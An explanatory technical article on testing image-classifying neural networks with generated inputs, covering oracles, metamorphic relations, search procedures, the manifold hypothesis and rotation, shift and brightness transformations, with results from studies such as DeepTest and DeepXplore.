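# Searching the input space of deep neural networks for failures: image transformations, occlusion, noise, scene models and generative latent spaces

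## How a neural network is tested with generated inputs

Testing a deep neural network with generated inputs means making new images, running the network on them and looking for wrong outputs. Researchers took up the practice in the second half of the 2010s and borrowed most of its vocabulary from ordinary software testing. A network's input space is the set of all inputs it accepts. For an image network, that is every array of pixel values of the right size. The hard part is deciding where to search, because nearly all of those arrays look like static. Testers therefore search much smaller regions: darker, rotated or partly covered versions of a real photograph, scenes that a simulator can render, or pictures that a generative model (a network trained on a dataset to produce new examples resembling it) can generate.

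### What a classifier computes

An image classifier takes a grid of numbers and returns one number per class. MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, appears throughout this research. Each picture has 28 by 28 pixels with values from 0 to 255, so a digit classifier takes 784 numbers and returns ten. Its last layer, called softmax, scales the ten scores so that they are positive and add up to one, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. If the output is 0.90 for "4" and 0.07 for "9", the classifier predicts 4. People usually call these numbers probabilities, though they are not measured chances of being right. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) calls them a surrogate for confidence. Some image networks return a quantity instead of a class, such as a steering angle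 computed from a self-driving car's camera image.

A square-root function can reject a negative number, but a classifier normally has no output for "none of these". Riccio and Tonella (2022) point out in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* that a classifier of animal pictures will label a photograph of a car as an animal without raising an error. The tester therefore has to keep to valid inputs, which are those a person would recognise as belonging to the network's domain.

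Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on a held-out test set. They split a labelled dataset at random, train the network on one part and measure how often it is right on the other. In *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026) report accuracies of 99.04% and 98.67% for two small MNIST networks, and 74.22% and 76.19% for two larger ones on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

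The training and test sets come from the same collection, so a condition that the collectors never photographed is missing from both. *DeepXplore*, which introduced one of the first tools for testing neural networks systematically, gives the example of a network that separates faces from cars but misclassifies images containing both a nose and a lot of red. A picture of a clown would expose the fault, but a random test set is unlikely to contain one. The tool found that a steering network built on Nvidia's DAVE-2 design correctly steered left for one road image but steered right, into the guardrail, for a slightly darker copy.

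Duan and colleagues took 100 MNIST images that the network with 99.04% accuracy had classified correctly and generated 10,000 variants of each. For every image, at least one variant changed the network's prediction. Finding one such variant is easy with so many attempts, and a changed prediction need not be an error, but the result shows that accuracy on test images is weak evidence of how the network behaves on inputs close to them.

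### The testing loop

The tester starts with an existing input, called the seed, which is usually a test image that the network classifies correctly. The tester alters the seed, for example by adding a constant to every pixel, moving an object in a simulated scene, or shifting a point in the latent space of a generative model (the space of vectors that the model turns into images), and runs the network on the result. A rule called the oracle determines whether the output counts as a failure. Even if the output passes, a drop in the network's certainty can suggest what change to try next. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) divides this process among a system under test, a manipulator that makes inputs, objectives that score them, and an optimiser that uses the scores to choose the next manipulation.

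The score goes by the name of fitness function. Maryam and colleagues use a common one:

fitness(x) = (score of the expected class) − (highest score of any other class)

For the output above, with 0.90 for "4" and 0.07 for "9", the fitness is 0.83. The fitness falls towards zero as the two scores get closer, and a negative value means the network predicts another class. Minimising the fitness therefore moves the search towards a misclassification even while the predictions are still correct.

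The search also depends on how much of the network the tester can see. Black-box access gives the tester only inputs and outputs, while white-box access adds the weights and the activity of individual neurons, which a search can use. However, Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues note in *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (2025) that black-box methods transfer more easily between different kinds of network.

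### Oracles

Unlike a photograph from a labelled dataset, a generated image does not come with its right answer, a gap that software testers call the oracle problem.

The most common solution is to give the new image the label of its seed. If the seed was a 5 and the change was small, the correct answer should still be 5, and any other prediction counts as a failure. This requires label preservation, meaning that the altered input keeps the correct answer of its seed. If a tool bends a 5 until it becomes a 6, the oracle will fail a network that correctly outputs "6" and pass one that wrongly outputs "5". When Riccio and Tonella had people check the valid images from five tools, the share that had kept the seed's label ranged from 9% to 100%, depending on the tool and the dataset.

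A metamorphic relation asks for less. It is a rule about how the output should respond to a known change of the input, and it can hold whether or not anyone knows the correct output. Mu et al. (2025), in *Improving Deep Learning Framework Testing with Model-Level Metamorphic Testing*, credit the idea to Chen and colleagues, who proposed it for ordinary programs. In the notation of *DeepRoad* (2018), which applied the idea to driving networks, a relation for a program p consists of a change f_I to the input and a matching change f_O to the output, such that

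p(f_I(x)) = f_O(p(x)) for every input x.

For a program that computes sines, f_I and f_O can both be a change of sign, since sin(−x) = −sin(x). A tester can check the program's outputs against this equation without knowing the correct sines. For a traffic-sign classifier, f_I might darken the picture slightly while f_O leaves the label unchanged, because a slightly darker stop sign is still a stop sign.

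Choosing a relation is harder for steering angles. In *DeepTest*, Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) first considered requiring the same angle before and after a change of weather or light. But a car can safely take a road at slightly different angles, so a strict relation raises many false alarms, while a loose one misses real faults. They instead required that the squared difference between the network's angle for the altered image and the human driver's angle be no more than λ times the network's average squared error on the original images, where the tester sets λ. This test combines a metamorphic relation with an inherited human label. Even this relation failed for large rotations. When an image is rotated by 30 degrees, the correct steering angle depends on what the picture now contains, so Tian and colleagues stopped counting violations from such transformations as bugs.

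Metamorphic relations also miss errors that a network makes consistently, because they compare the network with itself. For example, a network that reads a stop sign as a speed limit in both bright and dim light satisfies the relation. When the two outputs differ, the relation alone does not show which one is wrong. This is one reason to start from correctly classified seeds. Duan and colleagues treat a changed prediction as a sign of excessive sensitivity, not as a definite error. Relations can still be a useful partial substitute for labels. *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025) describes a vision network for Mars exploration and the general problem that space simulators do not produce the labelled maps testers need. It reports that a fitness function using geometric transformations gave the most varied tests, and that retraining on them gave an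 accuracy close to that of a search with true labels.

Differential testing gives the same input to two or more networks built for the same task and treats disagreement as a sign of failure. If one driving network steers left where the others steer right, at least one of them is probably wrong, and nobody has to label the image to find this out. Duan and colleagues ran their two MNIST networks on 10,000 generated digits and recorded 2,756 disagreements on average. The method needs a second network of comparable quality, and it misses faults that both networks share, which is a real danger when they were trained on the same data. It can also raise false alarms, because two good networks may disagree about a scrawled digit that two people would also read differently.

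### Decision boundary and failure boundary

Slowly closing the gap at the top of a clear handwritten 4 can turn it into a clear 9 over a hundred small steps. People might agree that the image is a 4 up to about step 40 and a 9 from about step 60, but disagree in between. A well-trained network might switch its prediction at step 50. That image lies on the network's decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the most probable class changes, and its scores for "4" and "9" are about equal. But neither answer is clearly wrong for that image, and the network has made no mistake anywhere along the path.

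A worse network switches from "4" to "9" at step 25, so until about step 40 it gives "9" for pictures that anyone would call a 4. Step 25 is therefore also on the failure boundary, the set of inputs at which correct behaviour turns into wrong behaviour. After about step 40 the network still predicts "9", but this is no longer a clear failure because the picture itself has become ambiguous.

Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, distinguish the decision boundary of a particular network from ambiguity, which is a property of the task. An input is truly ambiguous if more than one class has a probability above zero of being its correct label. Where a decision boundary lies outside the ambiguous region, the inputs between the two are misclassified. They also inspected the 300 MNIST test images with the most evenly spread scores from an off-the-shelf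 classifier and judged only 18 possibly ambiguous. This result rests on their own judgement and one classifier, but it is a reason not to take a network's uncertainty as evidence that an image is hard for people.

The failure boundary, where a network's behaviour changes from correct to incorrect, can be used to measure the network's quality. Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, describe this boundary with pairs of similar inputs, one that the network handles correctly and one that it does not. When their tool, DeepJanus, tested a poorly trained digit classifier, it found misclassified 5s that were still easy to read. The pairs for a better classifier included shapes that a person would find hard to identify. They also tested a lane-keeping network, which has no decision boundary between classes because it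 outputs a steering angle. The well-trained version began to fail almost only on roads too unrealistic to be built.

### Search procedures

Grid search tries every value in a fixed list for each parameter. Tian and colleagues used rotations from 3 to 30 degrees in steps of 3, and similar lists of ten values for six other kinds of change, which gave 70,000 images from 1,000 seeds. Anyone can repeat such a search exactly, but it doesn't test values between the grid points. The number of combinations also multiplies when parameters vary together, so ten values for each of seven parameters make ten million combinations per seed.

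Random sampling draws parameter values from a chosen distribution without using earlier results. It works better with many parameters, and the share of draws that cause failures estimates the failure rate under that distribution. Finding rare failures takes many draws.

Hill climbing starts at a seed, tries a small change and keeps it only if the fitness improves. It needs few runs of the network, but it can get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change worsens the fitness even though better inputs exist further away. *DeepTest* uses a similar greedy search, which applies two random transformations to an image and builds on the result only if it raises neuron coverage, the share of the network's neurons that the tests have activated so far.

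Genetic algorithms keep a population of candidates. Maryam and colleagues use a population of 25 latent vectors. In every round, the program generates an image from each vector, runs the classifier on the images and keeps the ten vectors with the lowest fitness. It refills the population by crossover, which joins the front part of one surviving vector to the back part of another, and by mutation, which adds small random noise. When a round brings no improvement, the program doubles the size of the noise to help the search escape a local optimum. The search stops at the first misclassification or after 250 rounds. DeepJanus adds a reward for candidates that differ from those already found, because an ordinary genetic algorithm tends to converge on one region of the space.

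Gradient ascent needs white-box access. It computes how a tiny change to each pixel would alter an objective, shifts all the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the objective, and repeats. Training uses a similar calculation but changes the weights instead of the image. In *DeepXplore*, the objective combines neuron coverage with disagreement between networks, which it increases by lowering one network's score for the seed's class while keeping the other networks' scores for that class high. The tool produced about one failure a second on a laptop. But it can only use image changes whose effect on the pixels has a usable derivative, and *DeepXplore* gives snow and rain as examples where that derivative is hard to compute.

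If any of these searches finds no failures, the network may still have some. A grid search shows at most that the network handles the listed points correctly.

### Testing and adversarial attack

An adversarial attack also looks for images that a network gets wrong, often with the same gradient calculation, but its purpose differs from that of testing. An attacker needs an input that works, however improbable, because the attacker will supply it, whereas a tester wants failures that are likely to occur in use. The classic attack adds a disturbance too faint for a person to notice. In their study of invalid inputs, Riccio and Tonella judge faint pixel disturbances more relevant to security than to ordinary functional testing, because almost nothing but a broken camera would produce them in the field. They apply this judgment even to tools published as testing tools, including *DeepXplore*'s.

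The tester also wants the failures to differ from one another. A developer learns little more from a thousand images that exploit the same weakness than from one. Duan and colleagues therefore count the different wrong classes a search produces from each seed, as well as the number of failures. Plausibility is harder to measure. ISO/PAS 21448, a safety standard for assisted and autonomous driving, requires developers to identify unsafe situations and show that they are sufficiently implausible, and to take countermeasures against any that are plausible.

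## Why images are harder to search than ordinary program inputs

A tester checking an ordinary function already knows a lot about its inputs. Weißl and colleagues give the example of a Java method, sum(x, y), that adds two integers. A Java integer runs from −2^31 to 2^31 − 1 (their paper misstates the range), and programming mistakes often show up at the ends of that range. Boundary testing tries five values for each argument: the minimum, the minimum plus one, an ordinary value such as 100, the maximum minus one, and the maximum. Two arguments therefore need 5² = 25 tests. One of these adds the maximum to itself, and because the true sum is too large for a Java integer, a method that returns an integer gives −2 without raising an error.

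There are 2^64 possible pairs of integers, and testing them all at a billion a second would take almost 600 years. Twenty-five tests can still be informative, because every pair is a legal input and the method treats most pairs the same way.

Tables also help the tester in ways that images don't. In a table of loan applications, each column has a name and a legal range, and some columns constrain others. For example, an applicant's years of employment can't exceed their age. A program can check these constraints and discard illegal rows before the test starts. The tester can also raise the income, leave everything else alone, and know exactly what has changed.

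### The share of images that mean anything

An MNIST image has 784 pixels with 256 possible values each, so there are 256^784 possible images, or about 10^1888. A computer trying a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10^27. *SINVAD* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020) describes the semantic manifold problem: only a minuscule fraction of a classifier's input space consists of meaningful images, and nobody can say clearly which regions those are.

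Research on image compression offers a way to estimate how small the fraction is. A model that estimates how probable each image is can also compress images, by giving shorter codes to the more probable ones. *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* (Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, 2025) compares such models on ImageNet64, a copy of ImageNet shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. The best model needs about 3 bits per colour value, compared with 8 for uncompressed storage. Each image has 12,288 colour values, so it takes about 37,000 bits to specify a typical ImageNet image and about 98,000 to specify an arbitrary array. On that basis, roughly one array in 10^18,500 resembles an ImageNet photograph.

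This estimate is crude. Densely textured pictures need many more bits than sparse ones, differences in preprocessing can shift the models' figures by half a bit or more, and ImageNet does not contain every kind of meaningful picture. But an error of half a bit would still leave the exponent above 16,000, so randomly sampling pixels will not produce a usable test.

Valid images are a tiny share of all pixel arrays, and a program cannot recognise them as it can recognise a legal table row. The only formal constraint is that values lie between 0 and 255, and every array in the search space satisfies it. The definition of a valid input relies instead on a person's judgement, so a search program cannot apply it without asking someone. Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024) concede in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* that their similar definition is not very rigorous, though they think people generally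 agree on where the boundary lies. The program usually has no specification to consult either, because the training data describe the required system only implicitly, as Byun and Rayadurgam (2020) point out in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*.

### Pixels and pixel distance

Income means the same thing in every row of the loan table, but the pixel in row 14, column 10 can be part of the pen stroke in one digit image and part of the background in the next. A pixel's extreme values are not special cases, because 0 is background and 255 is solid ink. Boundary testing with every combination of five values per pixel would need 5^784 tests, about 10^548, for a 784-pixel image, and would produce static. Meaningful changes involve many pixels at once. *Neural Density Estimation and Likelihood-free Inference* (2019) gives the position of objects and the direction of the light as ways a natural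 scene can vary, while its individual pixels cannot vary arbitrarily.

The tester also needs some measure of how far a new image is from its seed. The obvious one is the Euclidean distance, which squares the difference at each pixel, adds up the squares and takes the root:

d(x, y) = √( Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)² )

The Euclidean distance between two images' pixel values does not match how different they look to people. Suppose a 4 is drawn in white strokes two pixels wide. Its left upright is 9 pixels tall, its right upright is 18 pixels tall, and a crossbar joins them across a four-pixel gap at the foot of the left upright. Moving the whole digit one pixel to the right changes 50 pixels, which puts the shifted copy at a distance of 255 × √50 ≈ 1,803 from the original, though hardly anyone would notice the shift. Closing the gap at the top with a bar two pixels thick turns the 4 into a 9, but changes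 only 8 pixels, a distance of 255 × √8 ≈ 721. A tester who accepted every image within 1,000 of the seed would reject the shifted 4 and accept the 9 under the label "4".

Straight lines through pixel space are no better as routes from one image to another. Halfway between two photographs lies a double exposure.

### Fooling images

A plain classifier has no output for "none of these", so the best it can do with static is spread its class scores evenly. A 2014 experiment showed that two well-known networks of the time often concentrated their scores on one class instead.

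Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used an evolutionary search to find images that a classifier would place in a chosen class with high confidence, hoping that the images would be recognisable. Their program stored the best image so far for each class, repeatedly mutated one of them at random, and replaced the stored image of any class for which the mutant scored higher. One version started from noise and mutated the pixels independently. They tested it on LeNet, a digit classifier with an error rate of 0.94%. In fewer than 50 generations, each run produced images of static that LeNet classified as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence.

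This version worked less well on AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012. After 20,000 generations the median score over the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, although images for 45 classes scored 99% or more. A second version used a small evolving network to compute each pixel's colour from its coordinates, which tends to produce symmetrical and repeating patterns. The median score for these patterns reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations. Some patterns contained a fragment of their class, such as red stitching on white for "baseball", but people would not have guessed the label.

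Nguyen and colleagues' leading hypothesis is that classifiers can give meaningless images high scores because they estimate p(y|x), the probability of each class y given the image x, and so divide the entire input space among their classes. The region a classifier assigns to "baseball" may be far larger than the part that photographs of baseballs occupy, so an image deep inside that region can score highly without resembling any photograph. A model that also estimated p(x), the probability of the image itself, could discount a high class score when the image is improbable. If the hypothesis is right, a search over raw pixels that follows a class score could end at far more meaningless images than pictures of the class.

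Retraining with an extra class for fooling images did not help LeNet, even after fifteen rounds. For AlexNet, a single round cut the median score from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network had partly learned to recognise the pattern generator, since it also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made with the same technique into the new class.

AlexNet and LeNet are old networks, much weaker than current ones, so these figures do not show how easy it would be to fool a network trained today.

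### The manifold hypothesis

The manifold hypothesis gives testers some reason to hope for a smaller space to search. It holds that real data lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. In *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025) describe a manifold as a smooth curve or surface, or its counterpart in more dimensions, on which d coordinates are enough to describe the neighbourhood of any point. The number d is called the intrinsic dimension, and the surrounding space's dimension is called the ambient dimension. The surface of the Earth, for example, has an intrinsic dimension of two, for latitude and longitude, and an ambient dimension of three.

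A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. If someone photographs a mug on a turntable and changes only the turntable's angle, the photographs trace a closed curve in that space. Adding a lamp with a dimmer turns the curve into a two-dimensional surface. The natural distance between two photographs is the length of the shortest path along this surface. Two photographs can be close in pixel distance but far apart along the surface, like points on neighbouring turns of a coiled spring.

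*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) calls the hypothesis that natural images have a low intrinsic dimension controversial, but cites two observations by Goodfellow and colleagues in its favour. Every image has close neighbours that differ from it by small changes in contrast or brightness, and random pixels almost never form a meaningful picture. The second observation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a set can fill a tiny fraction of a space without having a low dimension. In a space of 784 dimensions, for example, a cube with sides half as long as those of the whole space fills only one part in 2^784 of it, but still has 784 dimensions.

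Direct measurements are better evidence. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (2013) cites a study of image patches of 3 by 3 pixels, each a point in nine dimensions, which lay close to a two-dimensional surface known as the Klein bottle. For whole images, Pope and colleagues looked at how quickly neighbours accumulate around a data point. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle gives four times as many points inside it, and in d dimensions the number grows by a factor of 2^d. If T_j(x) is the distance from image x to its j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate from k neighbours is

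d(x) = [ (1/(k − 1)) · Σ log( T_k(x) / T_j(x) ) ]⁻¹, summed over j = 1, …, k − 1.

In many dimensions the neighbours are all at nearly the same distance, so the logarithms are small and the estimate is large. Combining the estimates over whole datasets gave 7 to 13 dimensions for MNIST and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, depending on k. To check the method, Pope and colleagues used a generative model with 128 latent numbers and let only ten of them vary. The estimates for the resulting pictures of dogs were about ten.

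That check covers generated pictures, whose dimension has a known upper limit. For real photographs nobody knows the true value, and Pope and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be sure such data lie near a manifold. The method also assumes that neighbours are close enough for the data to be evenly spread between them. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, note that the method underestimates the dimension when a dataset is too small. The manifold hypothesis can be tested only if limits are placed on the manifold, because a sufficiently twisted curve passes through any finite set of points. The formal test in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* therefore fixes the dimension, the volume, the permitted error and a bound on how sharply the manifold may bend.

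Brown and colleagues also doubt that there is a single manifold. A handwritten 1 can vary in fewer ways than an 8, and turning a 2 into an 8 probably leads through shapes that are neither. They propose that the data form separate pieces of different dimensions, roughly one per class. To test this, they trained one small generative model per class and compared these with a single model trained on all the data with the same computing budget. On a score where lower means closer to real images, the separate models got 13.5 on MNIST and 36.8 on pictures of clothing, compared with 19.1 and 51.2 for the single model. Splitting the data at random instead of by class made both scores worse, so the extra parameters do not explain the gain. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, the separate models did worse than the single model, which Brown and colleagues attribute to too few examples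 per class. The pieces cannot always be cleanly separated, because people do write shapes between a 4 and a 9. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) also finds that the estimated dimension differs considerably between classes.

Guth and colleagues raise the more basic objection that plausible images do not always lie on a thin surface in pixel space. In their model of ImageNet64, the number of dimensions around an image depends on its content and on the size of the neighbourhood, and some images have full-dimensional neighbourhoods, where a small step in any direction leads to another plausible image. Two networks that they trained on separate halves of the data assigned nearly the same probabilities to images, so the finding is less likely to be an accident of one training run.

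The evidence supports the claim that most images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels would allow, and testing does not depend on a stronger claim. But a tester who knows the number of dimensions still does not know what the coordinates are. Even with perfect coordinates, a grid of ten values along each of 43 dimensions would have 10^43 points.

### Three ways to narrow the search

Most testing tools make small or harmless changes to real images, called seeds, so the tester gets a plausible image whose correct answer is already known. But these changes can't add new content. Darkening a photo of an empty road, for example, won't put a cyclist on it. The search is therefore limited to variations of scenes that someone has photographed.

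A simulator or drawing program gives the tester parameters with names and legal ranges, much like the arguments of sum(x, y). Changing one, such as the curvature of a road or a control point of a pen stroke, has a known meaning. But someone has to build this model of the input, and the search cannot reach anything the builder left out. Weißl and colleagues note that such models are usually unavailable for datasets as varied as ImageNet. A network may also fail on a rendered scene only because the scene looks artificial.

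The remaining option is to learn the space from data. Byun and Rayadurgam propose extracting a low-dimensional manifold from the training set and using it as a basis for judging the network, much as engineers use an abstract model of a system to judge its implementation. Kang and colleagues searched for images with a given fitness and got static from raw pixels but something like a digit from the latent space of a generative model. The learned coordinates have no names, however, and not every point is guaranteed to yield a valid image. If Brown and colleagues are right that the image data lie in separate pieces, some points must yield invalid images, because a generator that maps one connected latent space continuously to images also fills the gaps between the pieces. The generator also learns from the same kind of collection as the network under test, so it is unlikely to produce conditions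 that the collectors never photographed.

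## Darkening, blurring, rotating and shifting an image

The brightness slider in a photo editor changes every pixel of a picture, but the user sets only one number. An operation of this kind is a parameterised transformation. Write T(x, θ) for the image it makes from a seed x at the settings θ, where one setting leaves the seed unchanged. With the seed fixed, the tester searches over θ alone, so a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels poses a problem in one dimension instead of 150,528. If y is the seed's correct label and f gives the class that the network under test predicts, the tester wants settings θ in a permitted set Θ for which

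f(T(x, θ)) ≠ y.

As the slider moves, the images trace a curve through pixel space, like the photographs of the mug on its turntable.

### Formulas for the common transformations

Brightness and contrast share a formula that acts on each pixel value separately:

x' = clip(αx + β)

The factor α stretches or shrinks the differences between pixels, β adds the same amount to all of them, and clip replaces results below 0 with 0 and results above 255 with 255. With α = 0.4 and β = 0, a pixel value of 200 becomes 80. With α = 2 and β = 0, the values 130 and 250 both become 255, so the difference between them is lost. The lighting changes in *DeepXplore* keep α at 1 and vary only β.

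Rotation and translation move the pixels. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, measure positions (u, v) from the centre of the image and combine a rotation by an angle φ with a shift by (δu, δv):

u' = u cos φ − v sin φ + δu
v' = u sin φ + v cos φ + δv

Here θ consists of three numbers, δu, δv and φ. The new positions rarely coincide with whole pixels, so a program usually works backwards. For each pixel of the new image it finds the matching point in the old one and averages the four pixels around that point. If the point lies a fraction a of the way from the left column to the right one, and a fraction b of the way from the upper row to the lower one, bilinear interpolation gives

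(1 − a)(1 − b)·p₁ + a(1 − b)·p₂ + (1 − a)b·p₃ + ab·p₄,

where p₁ to p₄ are the upper left, upper right, lower left and lower right pixels. This averaging blurs the image a little. A white stroke one pixel wide, shifted sideways by half a pixel, turns into a grey stroke two pixels wide. Rotation also leaves empty corners, which the program has to fill with something, usually black.

Deliberate blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood:

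x'(u, v) = Σ k(i, j) · x(u + i, v + j)

The weights k form the kernel and add up to one. An averaging blur over 3 by 3 pixels has nine weights of 1/9. Gaussian blur makes the weights proportional to exp(−(i² + j²)/2σ²), so near pixels count more than distant ones. The parameter σ sets the strength of the blur.

### Bisection and what it misses

Suppose a network classifies a photograph correctly at full brightness (α = 1, β = 0) and wrongly at 40 per cent (α = 0.4). The failure boundary must then cross the interval between these settings at least once. Bisection locates a crossing by repeatedly testing the midpoint and keeping the half with one end classified correctly and the other wrongly.

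Say the network starts to fail just below α = 0.57. It gets the midpoint, 0.7, right, so there is a crossing between 0.4 and 0.7. It gets 0.55 wrong, which leaves the interval from 0.55 to 0.7. Five more tests, at 0.625, 0.5875, 0.5688, 0.5781 and 0.5734, confine the crossing to between 0.5688 and 0.5734. After seven halvings the width of the interval is

(1 − 0.4) / 2⁷ ≈ 0.0047.

A grid with that spacing would need 127 tests. Going further gains little because the images at the two ends now differ by only about one grey level, even in their brightest pixels.

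But suppose the same network also fails between 0.78 and 0.86. Because the network is correct at 0.7, bisection discards everything from 0.7 to 1 and misses both ends of this second failing range. If the network had been right at 0.4 as well as at 1, bisection could not have started. The method finds every crossing only if failure is monotonic, meaning that a network failing at one brightness also fails at every lower one.

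The rotation angles that fool a classifier do not necessarily form one continuous range. Engstrom and colleagues tested an ImageNet classifier on rotated versions of 50 randomly chosen photographs and found gaps between the angles that fooled it.

A safer method is to run a coarse grid first and bisect wherever two neighbouring points give different results. In the example, steps of 0.05 take 11 tests between the two ends, and the result changes in three intervals: between 0.55 and 0.6, between 0.75 and 0.8, and between 0.85 and 0.9. Bisecting each interval four times brings the total to 23 tests and locates all three crossings to within about 0.003. The grid could still miss a failing range narrower than 0.05.

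### Rotations and shifts together

Engstrom and colleagues tried 31 rotation angles from −30 to 30 degrees and five shifts along each axis, up to about a tenth of the image's width or height. That makes 31 × 5 × 5 = 775 variants of each image. Adding 13 levels of brightness would raise the number to 10,075. The order of the operations would then matter, because adding a constant after a rotation also lightens the black corners left by the rotation.

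Varying one parameter at a time would take much less computation, but it can miss most of the failures. On MNIST, the network classified 90% of the test images correctly at every shift in the grid, 71% at every angle, and 26% at every combination of shift and angle.

The table gives the accuracy of three ordinary classifiers under different searches. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies all 775 variants correctly.

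| Dataset | Unchanged images | One random variant | Worst of 10 random variants | Gradient search | Full grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 79.8% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 62.7% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 63.1% | 31.4% |

The gradient search took 200 steps per image, each in the direction that most increased the network's error, but found fewer failures than ten random guesses. This was surprising because gradient searches over raw pixels usually work well. To find out why this one did badly, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the error of a few images against angle and shift. The plots had many low peaks, where a search that only climbs gets stuck, and the MNIST plots also had large flat areas with no slope to follow. The researchers suspect that these obstacles are harder to get around with so few parameters. A tester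 who can see only the network's outputs is therefore at no disadvantage in this kind of test.

Rotating and shifting an image pushes part of it out of the frame, so Engstrom and colleagues repeated the experiment with each image on a larger black canvas, where nothing was lost, and trained networks on such images. On ImageNet the grid still cut accuracy from 73.6% to 15.4%. However, networks trained with black filling in the empty space lost a lot of accuracy when tested with mirrored image content there instead, and vice versa. Some of the failures in a rotation test may therefore come from what fills the corners.

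These networks are now old. Adding random rotations and shifts to their training data largely solved the problem on MNIST, where accuracy over the full grid rose to 96%. On CIFAR-10 it rose to 59%, and on ImageNet it rose only from 31% to 33%.

### Steering errors in DeepTest

Tian and colleagues made the same kinds of change to driving images. They tested the networks that had come second, third and sixth in a steering competition run by Udacity, an online education company. They altered the images' brightness, contrast, sharpness, angle and position, and also enlarged them, slanted them sideways and added fog and rain.

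An altered image counted as an error if it broke their metamorphic relation, which allows a squared error of up to λ times the network's average on the original images. They set λ to 5 for their main results. One network, Chauffeur, had an average squared error of 0.06, so deviations of up to √0.3 ≈ 0.55 passed. If this is on the scale they describe for the network's output, where 1 stands for 25 degrees, Chauffeur had to be about 14 degrees off for an error to count.

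To leave out large rotations and other changes that alter the correct angle, they dropped any setting of a single transformation at which the average squared error over all altered images differed from the original average by more than 0.03. But if brightening the road by some amount makes a network steer badly on most images, the average error also rises and this filter drops that setting, even though the correct angle has not changed. The counts therefore leave out some of the most systematic faults a network could have.

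With these thresholds they reported 6,339 errors. Fog and rain accounted for 5,189, combinations of transformations for 820, and single transformations for 330, including 144 for brightness, 56 for shifts and 13 for rotations. The totals depend heavily on the tolerance λ. Single transformations produced 23,391 errors at λ = 1 and 3 at λ = 10.

Tian and colleagues checked the reported errors by eye and judged 130 to be false positives, where the network's steering was safe. That is 2% of the total, but 8% of the errors from single transformations. They acknowledge that this check is subjective.

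The combinations came from the greedy search, which keeps an image altered by two transformations only if it raises neuron coverage. After each success, the tool adds both transformations to a queue. It then keeps trying on the same image, pairing a transformation from the queue with a random one, until too many attempts have failed.

The greedy search activated more neurons than single transformations did, and with fewer images. In Chauffeur's convolutional part, 100 seeds activated 46% of the neurons, 7,000 variants with one transformation each activated 75%, and 254 images from the greedy search activated 88%. It is less clear that activating more neurons exposes more faults. Tian and colleagues argue that neuron coverage tracks the variety of a network's behaviour, but its rank correlation with the steering angle was strong for only one of the three networks (0.78) and close to zero for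 the others (−0.10 and −0.11). The search also reuses saved images as starting points, so transformations accumulate, and the filter for unsuitable settings could not handle these combinations.

### Choosing the permitted range

If Θ allows rotations of up to 180 degrees, the search will soon turn a 6 upside down. The image now shows a 9, but the oracle still uses the seed's label, so it counts a correct prediction of "9" as a failure. Worse, a search for changed predictions will favor such images, because a good network changes its prediction on them.

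The range should therefore include only settings at which people would still give the image its original label. These settings depend on the class, since a half turn leaves an 8 looking the same but turns a 6 into a 9 and reverses an arrow on a road sign. They also depend on the seed image, since a photograph taken at dusk can be darkened less than one taken at noon.

A range can also be too wide because it leaves too little of the picture. Tian and colleagues enlarged road images by factors of up to six. If the frame keeps its size, a sixfold enlargement shows one thirty-sixth of the scene, and no driver could reliably choose a steering angle from that. Limiting each parameter separately doesn't prevent this problem when changes are combined. A photograph may be recognisable at 40 per cent brightness or under heavy blur, but not with both at once.

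The limits also depend on what images the network will receive in use. A camera bolted to a car tilts by a few degrees at most, whereas someone may hold a phone at any angle. Engstrom and colleagues limited rotations to 30 degrees and shifts to a tenth of the image to keep the variants visually similar to the originals, which is reasonable for a general classifier but far too wide for the car. A narrower range gives fewer false alarms but misses real failures outside it. A tester who is unsure where to set the limits can ask people to label images near them, which is practical when there are only two or three parameters.

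### Results for newer vision models

Small shifts still cause errors in image classifiers. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) tested XCiT-Small, a transformer-based classifier that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The model classified 82.0% of ImageNet test images correctly, but only 70.9% stayed correct under all of the whole-pixel shifts in a grid. The shifts were cyclic, so pixels pushed off one edge reappeared at the opposite one and no content was lost. The paper's redesigned version scored 81.8% on the original images and 81.3% when images had to stay correct under all of the shifts.

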